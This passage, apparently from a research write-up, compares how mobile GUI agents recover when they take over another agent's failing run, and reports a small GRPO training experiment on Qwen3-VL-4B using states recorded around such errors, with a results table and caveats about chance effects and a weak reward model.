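Mobile-Agent-v3-7B lost 14 points before any error occurred, and only 4.5 more because of the error. Its main difficulty seems to have been taking over an unfamiliar run at a point where another agent was about to fail. GUI-Owl-7B lost 13 points to the error, so agents with similar clean scores can differ a lot in how well they recover.

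Recovery also seems to depend on the kind of mistake. Agents recovered most often from the runs of models that tended to plan well but carry out the plan badly, for example by missing a button, and less often from the runs of models that tended to take a wrong route. This fits AnTrap's finding that agents learned to handle most action faults more easily than faults that made them lose their place in the task.

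Lim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on recorded states from around such errors. They used a version of GRPO that works without running a phone. The model generates possible next actions for a saved screen, and a separate reward model scores them.

| Training data | Success from a clean start (%) | Success after an error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| Standard data only | 23.1 | 16.9 |
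| Only states just after an error | 18.5 | 30.8 |
| 40% standard data, 35% just after an error, 25% just before | 27.7 | 26.2 |

Training only on errors gave the best recovery but slightly lowered success from a clean start, while the mixture improved both. The percentages are consistent with a test of 65 tasks, which would mean the mixture gained five successes from a clean start and three after an error. Either gain could be due to chance. The reward model is another reason for caution, because when Lim and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of possible recovery actions, it picked the better one in 49, which is no better than guessing.
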